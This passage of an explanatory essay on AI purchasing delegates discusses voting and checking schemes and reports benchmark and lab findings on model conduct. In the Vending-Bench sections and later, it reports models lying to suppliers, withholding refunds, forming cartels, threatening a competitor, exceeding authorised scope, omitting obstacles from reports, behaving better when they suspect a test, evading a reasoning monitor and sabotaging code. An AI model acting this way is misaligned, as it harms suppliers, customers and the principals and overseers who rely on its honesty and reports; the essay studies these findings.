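In the earlier example, a delegate that meant to bid $100 for a desk but was sometimes $20 too high or too low paid $105 on average. If three such delegates bid separately and the seller takes the best offer, the average price rises to about $110. If they instead submit their bids privately to a program that sends the seller only the middle one, the average price falls to about $102.30. These figures assume that the delegates err independently. If all three misread the same listing and bid $120, the middle bid is also $120.

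The program can take the middle of three prices, but it can't combine free text this way, so the delegates would need to put the price, quantity, delivery date and other terms into separate fields. The message to the seller should promise nothing beyond those terms. Voting on every offer in a 30-round negotiation also triples the cost of running the model.

Checking a deal is usually easier than negotiating it again. A checker can compare the final invoice with the seller's accepted offer and see whether the seller has charged for delivery that was promised free. Like a confirmation request, the check should use the seller's own figures, not the delegate's summary. But to decide whether $17,000 is a good price for a van, the checker would need much of the same judgement as the delegate. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems, where a model can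 verify individual steps, although they didn't test negotiations.

### A model, a rule or a person

A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the delegate's errors it will catch. In the example with half the errors shared, each agent is right 90% of the time, but the second catches only about 47 of every 100 errors the first makes. A cruder check that catches 60 of them is more useful, provided it doesn't block too many good deals.

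The frontier judges' results suggest a similar problem. If two judges are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, one would catch only about 40% of the other's errors. By the same calculation, the small models would catch more than half of a frontier model's errors, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier models'. But they would also dispute about a third of its correct decisions, so a principal who followed up every disagreement would waste a lot of time checking decisions that were right.

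| Checker | How it tends to fail | Overlap with the delegate's errors |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Finds the delegate's reasoning convincing | High |
| Another capable model | Misjudges many of the same difficult cases | Often substantial |
| A rule in code | Misses whatever its author didn't foresee | Low if it has its own data |
| A human | Gets tired, or approves by habit | Probably low when paying attention |

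A rule catches a hotel booking in the wrong town only if someone has written a test for that. But a seller can't sway it with flattery or a sad story, and text hidden on a web page can't change it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models also resist prompt injection better than a single model, though they aren't fully independent because their training data overlaps.

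For most purchases, it seems best to first use rules to check the actual price, payee and quantity, then use a second model for questions that need judgement, and refer only expensive or disputed cases to a person.

### Stopping is safer than sending false messages

Engineers who design networks of computers distinguish machines that stop working from machines that send false information. If agents can fail only by stopping, any answer that arrives is right, so two agents are enough to survive one failure. If an agent can give a wrong answer, two agents may disagree with no way to tell which is right. Three agents are enough to survive one wrong answer if a reliable program collects the answers and follows the majority.

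If the agents have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, they need a fourth agent to tolerate one faulty one. With only three, a faulty agent could tell one partner that the seller wants $100 and the other that he wants $120. When the partners compared these messages, neither could tell whether the third agent had sent conflicting prices or the other partner was misreporting what it had heard. Tolerating *f* faulty agents takes *f* + 1 agents in total if the faulty ones only stop working, 2*f* + 1 if they can give wrong answers but a reliable vote counter is available, and 3*f* + 1 without one.

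*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of talk slides, gives similar limits for players who may also collude. To do without a trusted go-between when they don't know each other's aims, the players must number more than three times the colluding and faulty ones combined. If everyone receives the same broadcast, the players can nearly do without the go-between when they number slightly more than twice the colluding and faulty ones. A shared log that all the delegates read could serve as that broadcast.

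A delegate that crashes before paying is therefore fairly easy to guard against, because another can take over after a set time. Guarding against one that makes up a payment account, as Claudius did, requires a vote or an independent record. A principal can do without a third agent by stopping whenever two disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that work this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they differed by enough, leaving the crew with backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

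For most purchases, not paying is the safe default when the two agents disagree. Withholding payment is less safe once the delegate has accepted an offer, because the principal may then be in breach of contract. It also gives no protection when both agents make the same mistake.

### Markets with a few faulty players

A principal can make her own delegates follow a voting procedure, but the other side's delegates will follow it only if it suits them. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) studied how to design rules that rely on players' incentives when a few players are faulty, meaning that they fail to act in their own interests. Everyone knows that at most *k* of the *n* players are faulty, but not which ones or what they will do. Eliaz looks for a set of actions such that, if the other non-faulty players keep to theirs, no non-faulty player would gain by deviating, whatever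 the faulty players do.

He proves that suitable rules exist for a wide class of goals if there are at least three players and

*k* < *n*/2 − 1

The goal must also meet two conditions. No single player can veto an outcome that all the others like best, and the choice must respond to players' preferences in a specific technical way. Tolerating one faulty player requires at least five players, and tolerating two requires seven.

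To see where the limit comes from, suppose a marketplace asks five delegates for a price they have all seen and uses whatever price most of them report. If one delegate reports nonsense, a second can't gain by lying to match it, because the other three still form a majority. With only three delegates, the faulty one and the liar could outvote the third.

Eliaz's result doesn't cover one buyer haggling with one seller, and it assumes that the players know each other's preferences, which is rarely true in a market. It would apply more naturally to the rules of a platform where many delegates trade. *Fault tolerance in large games* finds that games with many players are somewhat resilient to irrational behaviour even without specially designed rules.

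Eliaz's faulty players may be mistaken or malicious, and the same rules work for both. A marketplace that used these rules wouldn't have to find out whether a delegate was incompetent or disloyal, but it would have to keep the number of faulty delegates below the limit. If three of the five delegates run on the same model, all three could make the same misreading and form a majority for the wrong price.

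## Does rising capability turn a competence problem into a loyalty problem?

AI delegates make fewer mistakes than they did in 2025, so it's natural to wonder whether disloyalty will replace error as the main way they lose money. That could mean any of three things:

- Conflict makes up a larger share of what principals lose.
- Conflict costs principals more dollars than it used to.
- More capable delegates acquire aims of their own.

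The share can rise even if the other two claims are false.

### A larger share of a smaller loss

Suppose a delegate's errors cost $10 a purchase, and its maker's habit of steering customers to a favoured retailer costs another $1. Conflict is then 9% of the loss. A better model cuts the errors to $1 and changes nothing else. Conflict is now half of the loss, although the delegate is exactly as loyal as before and the principal loses $2 a purchase instead of $11. If *E* is the cost of error and *C* the cost of conflict, the share is

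*C* / (*C* + *E*)

which approaches 100% as *E* falls to zero, however small *C* is.

The change in share does affect what is worth fixing. When errors cost $10 a purchase, a tool that halves them saves $5, while a provider with no stake in the sale saves $1. When errors cost $1, the tool saves 50 cents and the independent provider still saves $1. Shopping agents probably haven't reached the point where the independent provider saves more, since even the best models in Visa's test failed nearly one attempt in five.

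Conflict can also cost more in dollars without any change in loyalty, because people delegate more work to a delegate that does it well. Suppose the firm in this example starts by delegating 1,000 purchases a year and loses $10,000 to error and $1,000 to conflict. With the better model, the firm delegates 5,000 purchases and loses $5,000 to each. Its total losses fall from $11,000 to $10,000, but its conflict losses grow fivefold, in proportion to the number of purchases.

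A more capable delegate might also increase the conflict loss on each purchase, for instance by judging more accurately how much extra a customer will pay without complaining. Whether it did so would depend largely on what its maker rewarded in training.

### Earnings and conduct on Vending-Bench

Andon Labs has published some of the most detailed behavioural evidence on whether capable delegates acquire aims of their own. During 2026 it tested successive models on Vending-Bench 2, its simulation of running a vending machine for a year, and described their conduct as well as their profits. The models first work alone. Some then compete at a shared location in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test where they can email, pay and trade with each other.

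The table puts the average balance from the solo runs beside the conduct reported from both versions.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored valid refund requests, proposed or joined cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
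| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, refused to join cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Under $7,343 | Joined cartels, but no other deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Under $7,343 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |

(The last two balances are upper limits, because neither model was in the top ten on Andon Labs' September leaderboard, where tenth place had $7,343.)

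The worst conduct was not concentrated at the top of the earnings table, where it should be if capability led to misconduct. The highest earner never lied, the second highest did, and Fable 5 started cartels despite earning little. Misconduct also rose and fell across the Claude models, with fewer kinds in Opus 4.8, more in Fable 5 and Opus 5, and no collusion in Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead by November with $16,484, according to 新智元, which doesn't describe the model's conduct.

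Opus 4.6 shows how misconduct can be profitable. It told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that company, although it had also ordered from competitors. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that the model got a 40% price cut by saying this. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 also said that refusing to pay refunds had saved hundreds of dollars. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., the model also took advantage of another player in a desperate situation.

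Opus 4.8, released a few months later, behaved better but ended with much less money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Many of Opus 4.8's problems as a trader had nothing to do with its honesty. It left the machine mostly empty, priced Coke far above its competitors' prices, and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run. Andon Labs suspects that too much reasoning filled its working memory, which forced it to summarise its records more often and so lose details. On a lower reasoning setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's result also suggests that an agent can earn a lot in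 this simulation without lying.

The collusion returned with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs found that a larger fraction of its emails were also about coordination.

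Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes this partly to breaking agreements with rival agents, but Opus 5 had no rivals in the solo runs that set the record. It broke those agreements in the Arena, 11 of them across six games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. In the Arena round that TechFeed describes, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

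In one of its two broken agreements, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the new price. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

These comparisons are rough because Andon Labs ran each model only a handful of times and chose which examples to publish. Its researchers acknowledge that the benchmark provides anecdotes more than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. The results don't show a link between capability and misconduct, though they don't rule one out.

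### Cheating on the principal's behalf

Even the worst conduct in the table isn't obviously disloyal. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, which saved the vending machine's owner 35 cents a can.

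In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a supplier as its previous distributor's prices. Every price was too low by nearly the same proportion, so this can't have been a slip of memory. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard Opus 5.5 lied to the supplier, but it did so on behalf of its principal.

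The principal may still regret it if her delegate fixes prices with competitors. This is a crime in the United States, and a company generally can't escape liability because its agent meant well. Suppose a delegate joins a cartel that earns its principal an extra $2,000 a year but has a 5% chance each year of costing her $100,000 in fines and damages. She loses $3,000 a year on average. A competent, faithful delegate would have known that she didn't want this, so the $3,000 is an agency loss, but it isn't a conflict loss because the delegate was trying to make her money.

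The supplier's lost income and the customer's unpaid refund don't count as agency loss because the principal doesn't bear them. Until someone sued, a principal who judged her delegate only by what it earned her could therefore rate a dishonest one very highly.

A delegate that lies well to suppliers could presumably lie well to its principal, so misconduct toward others is a reason for caution. But the ability to deceive isn't evidence that a delegate wants to deceive any particular person. Salespeople who bluff about competing offers, for example, don't necessarily steal from their employers.

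Opus 5 came closer to exceeding its mandate when it planned to install a second vending machine, although its job was to manage one. It also began selling goods wholesale to its rivals, with discounts for those that charged its preferred retail prices. Both were meant to increase the balance Andon Labs was judging it on, so they look more like excessive zeal for its assigned goal than pursuit of a separate one.

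### Instructions to win, and agents that suspect a test

The instructions in Vending-Bench encourage single-mindedness by making it the agent's primary goal to maximise profits and its bank balance, and by stating that it will be "judged solely" on the balance at the end of the year. A human manager would understand that the law still applied, but if a model takes these instructions literally, its misconduct reflects the instructions as much as the model.

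*Andon Labs*, a page of notes summarising Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview, quotes Arena instructions that also threaten agents with shutdown unless they are among the most profitable. An early version of the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. Because the instructions tie survival to profit, an agent that wants to survive would behave the same way as one that merely wants to follow orders. A better test of whether an agent has an aim of its own would make its survival cost the principal money.

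The shop is also simulated, and the models often detect this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The models might therefore behave worse in the test than they would in a real shop, much as people who would never cheat a shopkeeper will bluff in poker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has shown that current models can.

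Suspicion can also make an agent more cautious. Claude Fable 5.2, the model that suspected a test all year, recalled from a paper on the benchmark that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set response to price changes. It placed small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, finishing with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of this poor result.

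In other tests, Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told that its behaviour was being studied. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave it a task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice did the work in a couple of days, describes it as very tentative, and chose an unusually obvious trap.

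Anthropic has found signs of the same sensitivity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states suggested that it recognised a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

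Without that information, nobody can say how to adjust the Vending-Bench results. An agent that treats the simulation as a game may behave worse there than in a real shop, while one that expects an examiner to read its emails may behave better. Andon Labs found Fable 5 willing to lie and collude but not to commit insurance fraud, even when encouraged. It speculates that the model avoids easily detected conduct more than seriously harmful conduct. If so, a principal should worry most about the work she doesn't check.

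### Do larger models fail more randomly?

A different line of research suggests that capable models will mostly fail through inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same task to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias (the same wrong answer every time) and variance (scattered answers). They define incoherence as

variance / (bias² + variance)

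and measured it on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

On every kind of task, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the rise. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half, the halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were more incoherent.

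As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes on an artificial task, imitating a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. They interpret this to mean that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps, so they expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

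But incoherence is a share, so it has the same weakness as the share of losses due to conflict. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 5 and 15. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

A habit such as picking the top row can cause bias without any disloyalty. Even if variance accounts for most of the error in each purchase, bias may account for most of what a firm loses over thousands of purchases.

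The most important limitation for delegates concerns what the developer trained the model to do. Hägele and colleagues split bias further:

bias = departure from the training goal + gap between the training goal and the intended one

They believe the gap was negligible in their experiments, which had clear right answers, but worry that it would come to dominate wherever developers specify the goal badly. For example, a developer might train a shopping agent by rewarding it for the commission it earns. A more capable model would learn that goal more accurately, so its random errors would shrink, but it would still steer shoppers toward products that earn it more commission.

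The vending machine runs provide some support for both views. Opus 5.5's false price list shows careful, consistent deception in a task that takes thousands of messages. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but proposed it later in the same run, which looks more like incoherence than a settled plan.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authority

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision to safety concerns. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), adds that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

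Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported great progress on this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Although the problem seemed to disappear in that generation, it was serious enough to stop a release in the next. The test may not have covered whatever went wrong later.

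OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more awareness of being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.

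A delegate can exceed its authority without having an aim of its own. If the bakery's buyer signs for a van priced above his limit because he thinks it's a bargain, he has broken his mandate for the bakery's benefit. But the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that greater capability won't automatically make delegates respect their limits.

An agent that doesn't report obstacles is more worrying for a principal than one that lies to a supplier, because she is the one misled. peralice found something similar in Fable 5.2, which claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code. Such a model may care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. That aim would compete with the principal's, though it would be a narrow one left over from training.

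*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. Sabotage is harder to explain as eagerness to serve the principal. These case studies can show that a capable model may act against the people it works for, but not how often a purchasing agent would. The claim that delegates are acquiring aims of their own therefore has some support, but much less from commerce than the headlines about cartels suggest.

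### Able ministers and loyal ministers

Rulers have long faced a choice between able subordinates and loyal ones. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a competent vizier (a chief minister) is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots against the ruler will succeed. Weak rulers in particular may therefore prefer mediocre ministers.

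Suppose an enemy offers the vizier a reward worth 10 for joining a plot. The enemy is strong enough to win half the time. If the plot fails, the ruler punishes the vizier, which costs him 30. A vizier who can't tell a strong enemy from a weak one expects to lose 10 by joining:

½ × 10 − ½ × 30 = −10

A vizier who cannot tell a strong enemy from a weak one therefore stays loyal. One who can tell them apart joins the enemy whenever it is strong. Both viziers want the same things, so the second is unsafe to employ only because he knows more.

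This seems to contradict Huber and McCarty's model, in which the clumsy official broke the law and the skilled one obeyed, because the two cases involve different skills. Their official needed accuracy to comply with a limit, while the vizier uses judgement to decide when he can get away with treason. AI delegates may be gaining both abilities. An honest delegate is easier to verify when it misreads fewer fees, but a model that recognises tests could learn when misconduct is safe. Fable 5.2's response to one sentence about a benchmark is the closest parallel to the well-informed vizier, although nobody offered it a bribe.

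The comparison with a vizier fails if the delegate has nothing to gain. A vizier with no interest in the reward stays loyal however well informed he is, and a more capable AI delegate without competing aims does better work. The company behind the delegate may be more like the vizier, since it earns the commission and can learn which customers never check.

A ruler also has few ways to use a minister's ability without giving him power, whereas a principal can employ a very capable model and have her bank enforce the spending limit. Choosing a weaker model wouldn't guarantee loyalty, as Fable 5's cartels show. In the example at the start, the less capable delegate also costs $9 more per purchase in errors, so choosing it makes sense only if the better one would cause more than $9 of additional conflict loss. A ruler might accept a less able minister's errors because a single betrayal can kill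 him, but a shopper with a $300 cap has much less to fear.
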